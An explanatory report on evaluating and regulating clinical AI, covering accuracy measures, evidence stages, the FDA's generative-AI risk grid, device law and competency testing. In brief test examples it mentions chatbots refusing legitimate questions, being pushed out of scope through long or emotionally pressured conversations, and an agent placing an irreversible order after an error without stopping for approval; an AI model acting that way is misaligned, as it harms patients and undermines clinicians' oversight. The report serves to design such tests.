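# Requirements for Responsible Deployment of AI in Healthcare and Other Safety-Critical Sectors

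## What responsible deployment means and who has to show it

Responsible deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) means putting an AI system into use only when there is evidence that it is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place, and monitoring it afterwards. This matters most in safety-critical settings, where a mistake can injure or kill, such as hospital wards, cockpits, public roads and the control rooms of nuclear power stations. Deployment starts when a system's output can affect what happens to someone. An algorithm running on a hospital's live records is still being tested if nobody treating patients can see its results.

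Evidence that a system is safe applies to its intended use, meaning the stated purpose, users, patients and setting for which the developer offers and tests it. If a program reliably finds pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays when radiologists use it in a city hospital, a buyer still knows little about how well it will work for children, or in a rural clinic where a nurse reads the result alone.

Drugs and conventional medical devices go through a fairly settled sequence of tests before they reach patients, but AI has no agreed equivalent. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) described considerable debate over which tools need evaluation, how to do it, and who is responsible for it.

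### Kinds of clinical AI and the scale of their use

Image readers analyze scans and photographs. Software in a portable heart-ultrasound machine, for example, can offer a diagnosis on the spot. Risk scores estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate or fall ill. An algorithm may, for instance, scan a patient's electronic health record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert the ward. This alert is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient.

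Note writers, or ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the record, and sometimes the bill and a treatment plan. Chatbots talk to patients directly. The company Limbic, for example, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Both kinds use generative AI, which produces open-ended text, images or other content. Finally, some systems act on their own. Autonomous screening software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, issues a result from a photograph of the retina without waiting for a clinician to read it.

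In September 2026, a US government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the agency's public list that month, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology. The FDA cautions that the list is not exhaustive. The agency authorized 27 such devices in 2017 and 335 in 2025. Almost all the listed devices (1,553) came through the 510(k) route, which is open to products substantially equivalent to one already on sale and, as Mesko notes, requires no new clinical trial.

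The list is also a poor guide to the AI tools hospital staff encounter day to day. ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people in 2026, mostly quality, safety and risk managers. They encountered ambient scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support built into the health record (31%) and chatbots or assistants for clinicians (31%). Yet as of September the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains part of the gap. US law excludes administrative software from the definition of a medical device, along with decision support that meets certain conditions. The ECRI survey is small, but it is consistent with the work of Angus and colleagues, who found scribes spreading very rapidly with little evaluation of their effects on health. They put adoption of AI in imaging,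 which the FDA does review, at 90% of US health systems. Outside hospitals, they counted more than 350,000 mobile health apps, many of which use AI.

### The model, the product and the people using it

A test of "the AI" can evaluate the model, the product or joint performance. The model is the trained mathematical function that turns an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a probability. The product is the model plus everything else the buyer receives: the feed of patient data, the threshold at which an alarm sounds, the screen and the instructions. Joint performance is how well the product and the people using it do a task together, and neither the model's accuracy nor the clinicians' skill is enough to predict it.

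Each of the three can fail even when the other two are sound. An accurate model makes a bad product if the blood results it needs arrive two hours late. A good product can still do harm if nurses have learned to ignore it, or if a tired doctor follows it when it is wrong (overreliance, or automation bias). Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* that, because most clinical AI exists to help people decide, the relevant comparison is between decision makers with the tool and those without it, not between doctors and the model alone.

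Regulators accept in principle that developers should focus on "the performance of the human-AI team". The UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) repeats this earlier shared principle in *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, which it wrote with its American and Canadian counterparts. Practice has lagged, at least for generative AI. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which fewer than 6% of evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

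### Reading an accuracy figure

Developers usually report a model's performance in a few standard measures, which an invented example can explain. A hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom later develop sepsis, and the software gives each patient one of three risk scores.

| Risk score shown | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
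| 30% | 210 | 30 | 180 | 14% |
| 3% | 640 | 10 | 630 | 1.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

In this example, the alarm sounds at a score of 30% or more. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alarm sounds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it stays silent, here 630 of 900, or 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 360, or 25%, which means three in four alarms are false.

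Raising the threshold to 80% for the same model lowers sensitivity to 60%, and raises specificity to 90% and positive predictive value to 40%. The ward has 210 fewer alarms but misses 30 more cases of sepsis. Whether the reduction in alarms justifies the missed cases is a clinical judgment that no accuracy figure can settle.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the lower threshold is used, with the same sensitivity and specificity, in a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis. For every 1,000 patients, the alarm sounds for 9 who have sepsis and 297 who do not, so about 3% of alarms are right. A developer could correctly report the same sensitivity and specificity for both settings, but staff in this ward would find the tool close to useless.

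The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The patient who develops sepsis scores higher in 67,500 of them and ties in 17,100, so the AUROC is (67,500 + 8,550) / 90,000, or about 0.85. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

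AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patients, not whether they are accurate as probabilities. That property is called calibration, and it is poor in the example. Only 40% of the patients with a score of 80% developed sepsis, and the scores together imply about 202 cases when there were 100. Halving every score would nearly fix the calibration without changing the AUROC. With the original scores, a doctor who starts treatment whenever the risk passes 50% would have treated 150 people based on a risk estimate twice as high as it should be.

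These calculations leave out how nurses and doctors respond to the alarm. Suppose an alarm has 90% sensitivity, but the nurses, worn down by false alarms, act on only half of the correct ones and stop looking for sepsis in patients without an alarm. The ward then catches 45 cases in 100. If the same nurses used to catch 55 unaided, the alarm has made care worse.

### The order of evidence

Developers and hospitals can gather evidence in a rough order, from cheap and harmless tests to those that involve patients:

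1. Tests on stored data compare the model's outputs with known answers, and external validation, which uses data from places or periods that played no part in building the model, shows whether its accuracy survives a move.
2. Tests with users on prepared cases show whether people decide better with the tool than without it, including on cases the tool gets wrong, as researchers at Ohio State University have done with nurses.
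3. A silent trial, which runs the system on live data while hiding its outputs from those giving care, shows whether it copes with current patients and with late, missing or untidy records that prepared cases leave out.
4. Trials on patients show whether care and health improve once staff see the outputs and act on them.
5. Postmarket monitoring, which checks a product after it is in use, can reveal harms too rare for a trial to catch, and drift, a change in performance over time because patients, practice, data or the model have changed.

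The stages do not replace one another. A silent trial gives better information about the data than prepared cases do, but none about the users, so a hospital that goes straight from stored data to a silent trial still does not know what its staff will do with the output. Park and colleagues describe a similar five-phase scheme modeled on drug trials, but they note that a drug's ingredients stay the same, whereas a change to a model or its data may send a developer back through several phases at once.

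Monitoring has proved useful elsewhere in medicine. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to a US incident database helped reveal the problem, which led to a warning and adjusted dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

Few authorized AI devices have public evidence from trials on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had links to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and three had evaluations of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Such a search can miss trials registered under another name, and it excludes unpublished tests that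 developers submitted to the FDA. Even if it missed nine in ten evaluations, about 2% of the devices would have been tested on patient outcomes.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to MedTech Dive's account of an August 2026 agency discussion paper. That approach depends on good monitoring, which is weak at present. ECRI points out that no central system tracks how often AI tools in healthcare give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach a patient. In its survey, 31% of respondents had seen an output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, which may be the most worrying of the three figures. ECRI has since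 won an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

### Who owes what

The developer must tell buyers what the system is intended for, provide evidence that it performs in that use, and be honest about where it does not. For products the law covers, the regulator decides whether that evidence is good enough to allow sale. The deployer, usually a hospital or clinic, puts the system into use and is responsible for testing it on its own patients and records beforehand (local validation), training staff, monitoring results, and stopping the tool if it fails. Clinicians weigh the output against the patient in front of them and report errors. When a patient uses a chatbot at home, there may be no deployer or clinician in between, and nearly all the responsibility falls on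 the developer.

People in the field disagree about how much responsibility each party should carry. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Participants in a medical imaging workshop described in *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* (2026) saw a conflict of interest in that arrangement and wanted independent hospital staff to check whether a product does as well on local data as its seller advertises. They still expected clinicians to bear the final responsibility for patients. One provider in the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations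 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that a hospital is also accountable if it installs a model, forgets about it and fails to notice when it breaks six months later. Others in the same study replied that shared accountability may leave patients wondering who is responsible for their care.

Much of this dispute concerns blame after an injury. It is easier to decide who should produce the evidence beforehand, because that depends largely on who can get it. Only the developer knows how it built the model and on what data, while the hospital is the only one that can observe its own patients, records and staff. An individual clinician sees one case at a time and cannot work out an error rate from that, so the claim that "a doctor checks every result" also needs testing. According to Health Data Management, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, made this point about X-rays, saying that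 requiring a clinician to look at the image does not show how often a brief look catches a serious mistake.

The division breaks down when one organization both builds a model and uses it, as academic hospitals do with their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for these models rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026). For purchased products, the ordinary case, *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) proposes making deployment conditional on a document that names who is responsible for developing the model, integrating it, validating it locally, monitoring it, training its users and reviewing incidents, and who has the authority to suspend it.

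## Defining the use and grading its risk

Nobody can judge whether a system is safe enough for a job until its developer has written down what the job is. Risk analysis also starts with that description. In *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, sets out a way to find software risks that builds on a clear description of the product and its intended use.

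### An intended use that a test can fail

Take an invented sepsis alert whose brochure reads "AI software that helps clinicians identify patients at risk of sepsis". No test could prove this wrong. The developer could try the software on intensive-care records and sell it to a maternity ward without contradicting a word of it. A usable statement for the same product might read:

> Every hour, the software estimates the probability that an adult on a general medical or surgical ward will develop sepsis, by a stated clinical definition, within six hours. If the probability is 30% or more, it alerts the patient's nurse, who examines the patient within 15 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor. It is not for use with children, pregnant patients or patients in intensive care. Staff must not use a low score to rule out sepsis or to skip routine observations.

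Each part of the statement gives a tester something to check.

| Part | In the statement | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the risk of sepsis in the next six hours | Whether alarms come before doctors have already started treatment |
| User | The patient's nurse | Whether ward nurses, as opposed to sepsis specialists, respond correctly |
| Patients | Adults who are not pregnant | Whether the test records come from such patients |
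| Setting | General wards | Whether blood results and vital signs arrive there in time |
| What the output leads to | An examination within 15 minutes | How many alarms a nurse gets per shift, and how many examinations happen |
| Excluded uses | Ruling out sepsis, skipping observations | Whether nurses check patients with low scores less often |

The developer still has to add pass marks, such as a minimum share of cases caught and a maximum number of alarms per shift. It should set them before testing, because almost any result looks acceptable to someone who sets them afterwards.

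### The FDA's two axes

In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that proposes a way to grade the risk of a stated use. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency will expect from developers.

One axis of the grid describes what the software does and how independently. It has four positions, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists with some of the agency's examples:

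- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision, such as starting a set of clinical orders that a doctor oversees.
- Fully autonomous action, in which the software prescribes or orders by itself.

The other axis is the harm, from limited to severe, that could result from relying on a wrong output. Risk rises along both axes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance, gives more of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit or on how to adjust a daily insulin dose ranks high, although all three only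 provide information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

Developers cannot move a product down the activity axis by softening its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA regards directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. "People with readings like yours usually take two more units tonight" contains no instruction, but many patients would treat it as one.

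### The same tool in a patient's hands

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether functions used by patients carry more risk than those used by professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The agency raises a similar question about generalists using a tool in place of specialists. Someone at home with chest pain also has only the tool's output to rely on, whereas a nurse can examine the patient and read the record.

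The harm a tool causes can depend on how it is used, even when its accuracy stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a symptom checker handles 100,000 conversations a month, 1% of them with people who need emergency care, and wrongly tells 5% of those people that they can wait. That makes 50 dangerous answers. If patients read the answers directly and 40% follow them, 20 people delay emergency care. If nurses read every answer first and correct four in five of the errors, ten wrong answers reach patients and four people delay. If the nurses have come to trust the tool and correct only one in five, 16 people delay.

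The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, wants the grade to depend on who reviews the output, how qualified they are and how urgent the decision is. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends changing a medication now. This rule is better than sorting by user alone, but it would still put most symptom chatbots high on the grid because they usually have no reviewer.

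### Two older ways to grade risk

IMDRF published an earlier scheme for medical software in September 2014. It sorts software into four categories, from I to IV (the highest), based on how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's information is to the decision.

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
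| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

An alarm that directs a nurse to a patient with suspected sepsis would probably fall in category III, since it drives care in a critical condition. The regulators wrote the scheme for software whose main product is information, so it has no separate level for software that acts alone. The top category can include both a program whose diagnosis a doctor acts on at once and a program that starts treatment itself, whereas the FDA's grid separates them. The two schemes are closer in how they account for patients. The 2014 scheme moves software for a serious condition up to the critical row if lay people use it without professional support.

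Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the developer lists what could go wrong in the intended use and in foreseeable misuse, traces how each hazard could injure someone, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The developer then adds controls and estimates the remaining risk. Design changes are preferred, followed by protective measures such as a second check, then warnings and training.

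Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees the FDA's axes as matching this approach. More autonomous software gets less oversight, so its errors are more likely to cause harm. The match is loose, however, because the grid leaves out how often the software is wrong. An autonomous system that errs once in 100,000 decisions may hurt fewer people than an advisory system that errs once in 20. The grid is therefore most useful before anyone knows the error rate, for deciding how much evidence to gather. Once testing has produced error rates, hazard analysis can use them.

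The FDA also blurs the distinction between the probability and severity of harm. According to Innolitics, the agency may rate the consequences of an error as more serious when the user is a patient, who cannot verify the answer. But a patient's failure to spot an error makes harm more likely without making it more severe. The distinction matters when choosing controls, since adding a reviewer lowers the probability of harm, while taking dangerous drugs off a prescribing system's list lowers its severity.

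### Three products on the grid

The FDA wrote its grid for generative AI, but the same questions apply to an ordinary risk score. The table gives two hazards for each of three products.

| Product | Hazard | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital sepsis score | The score stays low as a patient deteriorates, and staff find that reassuring | The nurse, at the next routine observations |
| Hospital sepsis score | Repeated false alarms teach nurses to ignore a correct one | A manager who tracks responses to alarms |
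| Symptom chatbot for the public | It tells someone having a heart attack to wait | The user or a relative, if they doubt the answer |
| Symptom chatbot for the public | It sends someone with a harmless complaint to the emergency department | A triage nurse, after the worry and the journey |
| Prescription renewal system | It renews a drug that has become dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing | A pharmacist who can see the blood results |
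| Prescription renewal system | It refuses a renewal, and the patient abruptly stops an epilepsy drug | The patient, if there is a person to call |

The sepsis score's risk grade depends partly on how the screen presents it. A number in the corner of the record is non-directive, but an alarm that sends a nurse to the bedside directs action. With either design, a patient whose sepsis is missed can die, so the score belongs near the severe end. Because nurses already observe these patients, the evidence should show that the score adds to what they would notice unaided. This requires external and local validation, a silent trial that counts alarms per shift, and tests with nurses that include cases the score misses. Given the severity, the hospital should also compare patients' outcomes as it introduces the alarm ward by ward.

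The chatbot needs stronger evidence before release because it directs action, the consequences can be severe, and often nobody checks the answer. Innolitics lists relevant tests from the FDA's paper, including how quickly a system escalates as symptoms worsen, whether it avoids giving false reassurance, and how it performs across dialects and levels of literacy. Testers should count unnecessary referrals separately from missed emergencies. In the calculation above, a chatbot that sent all 100,000 users to hospital would miss no emergencies but would send 99,000 people there unnecessarily. After tests with actors playing patients, the developer needs to run a study with members of the public, because they may leave out the most important symptom.

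A system that renews prescriptions takes action, and it is supervised if a doctor approves each renewal and autonomous if not. Its place on the other axis depends on which drugs it may renew, so a developer can lower the grade by excluding blood thinners, for example. The first tests could use past requests with hazards added, such as a new drug that interacts with the old one. The system could then run silently alongside doctors, and later with a doctor approving every renewal, as Utah has required at the start of one prescribing pilot.

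The number of approved renewals matters too. If doctors find no harmful renewal among the first 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number checked. At 10,000 renewals a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 harmful ones. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, doctors would have to check about 30,000 renewals and find no harmful ones. Lenz expects sample sizes to be a challenge for developers, and the FDA has asked for advice on setting them.

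Developers can also restrict what the generative part of a product decides. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025 that puts a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. Yet nine months later the FDA still counted zero authorized generative AI devices, so the definition of such a device seems unsettled.

### Objections to the grid

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from another law firm, identifies three gaps in the grid. The grid does not help a developer tell whether its product is a medical device. It does not specify the evidence required in each region of the grid, although the FDA says evidence could scale with risk. It also does not map onto the existing US device classes, which run from I (low risk) to III (high risk).

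The first gap matters because the legal boundary already shapes what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A hospital can still use the grid for a tool the FDA does not regulate, since a wrong answer does the same harm either way.

The missing evidence levels are harder to work around. Two careful reviewers could agree on a product's position and still ask for very different studies. But setting the evidence required for each cell would worsen a problem the Chamber raises: a small difference in how a company describes its product could bring a much larger regulatory burden. Companies would then design products to avoid crossing a boundary instead of to address the risk. The Chamber asks for requirements that rise gradually, and for clear criteria and worked examples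 for placing a product on each axis. The examples would help most, because they would reduce disagreement without creating sudden jumps in requirements.

Lenz objects that the FDA expects developers to set acceptance criteria in advance but does not discuss how to write the design requirements behind those criteria when outputs vary and the product keeps changing. She says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk. The agency received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

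### When use drifts

People often use a tool in ways its developer did not specify. Emergency staff may use a sepsis score that was tested on general wards, or a manager short of intensive-care beds may start using it to decide who gets a bed. The model is unchanged, but the patients or the consequences are different, so the original risk grade and evidence no longer apply.

Generative AI makes it easier for use to drift beyond the intended purpose because users can type anything. Someone might ask what a blood-pressure reading means, then whether to double tonight's tablet. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is therefore considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations, not just single answers. Tools built for other purposes can also end up being used for healthcare. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models reported using one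 for mental health, although the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots.

A developer can build some exclusions into the product rather than rely on the manual, which will not prevent much unintended use. For example, the sepsis score can be left out of children's records, and the chatbot can pass questions about doses to a pharmacist. Testers can try to push a chatbot out of its scope through long conversations or emotional pressure. The FDA's proposed tests would also count refusing legitimate questions as a failure. Once a tool is live, the hospital can check for use in the wrong wards or by the wrong staff. If an unplanned use is common and worth keeping, it needs its own intended-use statement, risk grade and tests.

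## Finding out what United States law requires

The United States has no single law for clinical AI. A developer first works out whether its product is a medical device, then which route to market it must take, and then how much it may change the product after sale. All three answers depend on the intended use, so a developer that rewrites its intended-use statement may change its legal duties. Federal rules for health-record software and a growing set of state laws apply separately.

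### Deciding whether a product is a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of that definition, including some clinical decision support. To qualify for the exemption, decision support must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
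2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that finds pneumonia on X-rays fails the first criterion. A symptom checker for the public fails the third because its users are patients. A program that compares a doctor's prescription with published guidelines and shows the relevant passage could meet all four. A sepsis alert probably fails the fourth because a nurse with minutes to respond has no time to work through the reasons for a score. In its guidance, the FDA also treats software for time-critical decisions as a device.

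The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation rather than a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. Because this is enforcement discretion, the product is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without Congress. Developers no longer have to add options that no doctor would choose in order to avoid device requirements. But a doctor who sees a single answer has less reason to think of others, and developers don't have to test for overreliance before selling a product that the FDA does not review.

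The FDA also loosened its guidance on wellness products that month. Under certain conditions, wearables can now report measures such as blood pressure without review if the maker offers them for general wellness and not for managing a disease. The diabetes company Dexcom had already added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give personalized wellness recommendations, and it said this needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the publication that the FDA had not changed how it regulates AI tools that count as devices.

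The legal test depends on what the maker intends, so general chatbots mostly fall outside FDA review because their makers do not offer them for a medical purpose, even if people often use them for one. A company that advertised its chatbot as a treatment for depression would struggle to argue that it had no medical purpose. The most heavily used health AI can therefore get the least scrutiny. According to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a 2026 commentary by the law firm Steptoe, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, while the FDA has not authorized any AI device for mental health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

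### Choosing a route to market

A product that is a device, and not one of the low-risk types exempt from premarket review, normally takes one of three routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, called the predicate, is already legally on sale | The product has the same intended use and is as safe and effective, despite any technical differences |
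| De Novo classification | The risk is low or moderate, but there is no predicate | General rules, plus any special controls written for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high (class III) | The product itself is safe and effective, normally on evidence from clinical trials |

A De Novo decision creates a new category, and later products can use the first product in it as their predicate. The FDA granted De Novo status in 2018 to IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. A later competitor can compare its product with IDx-DR and may not have to produce the same kind of evidence.

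The counts by Mesko and Lunde showed that nearly all listed AI devices came through the 510(k) route and that few have a public record of a prospective trial.

The FDA cleared UpDoc, the insulin app mentioned in the previous section, based on a comparison with its predicate, an earlier insulin dose calculator called d-Nav. A doctor sets a treatment plan for an adult with type 2 diabetes, and UpDoc tells the patient how to adjust the dose. The company's summary, enclosed with the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), lists the main differences between the two devices. UpDoc lets patients report their readings by voice or chat, and it records symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention. The FDA cleared UpDoc 85 days after receiving the application, under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value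 calculator".

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The evidence consisted of software testing, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents and tests with patients and clinicians. This evidence is defensible for a product that calculates doses with a fixed formula, as its predicate did. The tests with users matter a great deal, though, because a correct formula will produce a wrong dose if the app gets a spoken glucose reading wrong.

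In human factors testing, people who resemble the intended users carry out the critical tasks, usually in a simulated setting, while observers record mistakes and close calls. FDA guidance from 2016 suggests at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. With 15 participants, a mistake that one user in ten would make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but a mistake that one in 50 would make has only a 26% chance. The method is therefore much better at finding common problems, such as a confusing screen, than rare errors.

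Human factors testing also leaves out most of how well people and AI perform together. It checks whether people can operate a product safely, not whether they make better decisions with it. A doctor could read every screen correctly and complete every test task while following a wrong recommendation. The FDA's public list of AI devices does not record which products were tested with users, so a hospital has to read each decision summary or ask the developer.

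In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that developers of AI devices submit descriptions of the model, the data behind it, the user interface, the validation results and the plan for monitoring performance. The guidance includes a sample model card, a short public summary of these points. Neither draft nor final guidance is legally binding, but a draft carries less weight. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finalizing this draft on the FDA's lower-priority "B-list", along with a separate draft on human factors information. That fiscal year ended in September 2026, so developers should check the current status of both documents before planning a submission around them.

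### Changing a product after clearance

A developer must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a metal implant better than software that its maker updates every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the developer describe future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has cleared the plan, the developer can make those changes without submitting a new 510(k).

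UpDoc's plan covers six categories of change, including new languages, new insulin products and new ways of collecting data. For example, the company may import glucose readings from Apple's health app if it first shows that they exactly match values typed in by hand, with no unit-conversion errors. It must also rerun its software tests, pass all of them, and notify users of the change.

Under the plan, UpDoc cannot let a language model choose the dose. Every modification must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose, and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. Offering the app to people with type 1 diabetes would also fall outside the plan, since the clearance excludes them. According to the FDA's letter, selling a modified version without a required new submission would make the product adulterated and misbranded, in violation of federal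 law.

Some permitted changes are substantial, such as raising the maximum insulin dose that doctors may configure and adding features that adjust doses for meals. Replacing the language model that talks to patients is not among the six categories, and the decision summary never mentions a language model. Before replacing it, the company would have to judge for itself whether the change could significantly affect safety. If a new model misunderstood "fifteen" as "fifty" slightly more often, the problem would be hard to spot without a test for that error.

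### Competency tests for generative AI

Fixed test sets work poorly for a product that accepts any question and may answer the same one in different ways. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper therefore borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors, who take exams, work under supervision and are periodically reassessed. A developer would first benchmark the device, then confirm the results in more realistic clinical conditions. The agency would evaluate the finished product as users receive it, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying model.

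Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover, in four groups.

| Group | What the tests would cover | A failure they should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty | A confident answer based on outdated advice |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | A dose that ignores the patient's poor kidney function |
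| Generalizability | Repeated and reworded questions, long conversations, different groups of patients | Different advice when the patient rephrases the question |
| Agentic skills | Planning, using other software, stopping for human approval | An irreversible order placed after another program returned an error |

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rough order of rigor: a test on stored inputs from real patients, a silent trial, conversations with actors playing patients, a review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study. Hall Render points out that the FDA does not suggest every device would need a prospective study.

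The agency is considering whether to judge open-ended outputs against the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or against the performance of a median clinician. If a panel recognizes 95% of emergencies in a set of cases and the median clinician recognizes 85%, a chatbot that recognizes 88% would fail by the first standard and pass by the second. The median clinician is a sensible comparison for a tool that would take over an ordinary appointment, but a poor one for a tool that specialists would use.

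The paper also leaves open the possibility that a language model could grade the answers, if it is independent of both the device company and the model's developer. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, welcomes the idea because expert reviewers are expensive. But a grader can make the same mistakes as the product if both were trained on similar text. Innolitics suggests checking the grader against a sample of cases marked by humans, which would help if the sample includes the rare, dangerous cases. Public benchmarks have another weakness, which the FDA recognizes, because their questions may already be in a model's training data.

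In its October 2026 comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because a general label could imply humanlike ability. It asks instead for tests of specific tasks within the intended use, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. It also wants the FDA to work with industry and standards bodies on the tests, and to give examples of when a silent trial would be enough to support a decision.

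The Chamber has a good point about the label. An exam for doctors is informative partly because people who can answer hard questions can nearly always answer easy ones, and that does not reliably hold for AI. But the FDA is right that nobody can test every conversation. Developers could address both concerns by drawing test cases from the stated use, in proportion to how often each kind occurs, and then adding more of the most dangerous kinds. They should report results for each task, so that readers can see a low score for emergencies even if the score for medical knowledge is high.

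In Regulating a Moving Target, Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation new names for verification and validation, which device companies already do, and doubts that the new terms make things clearer. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Few of the people debating the FDA's paper would disagree, since their dispute is over how much evidence each level of risk should require.

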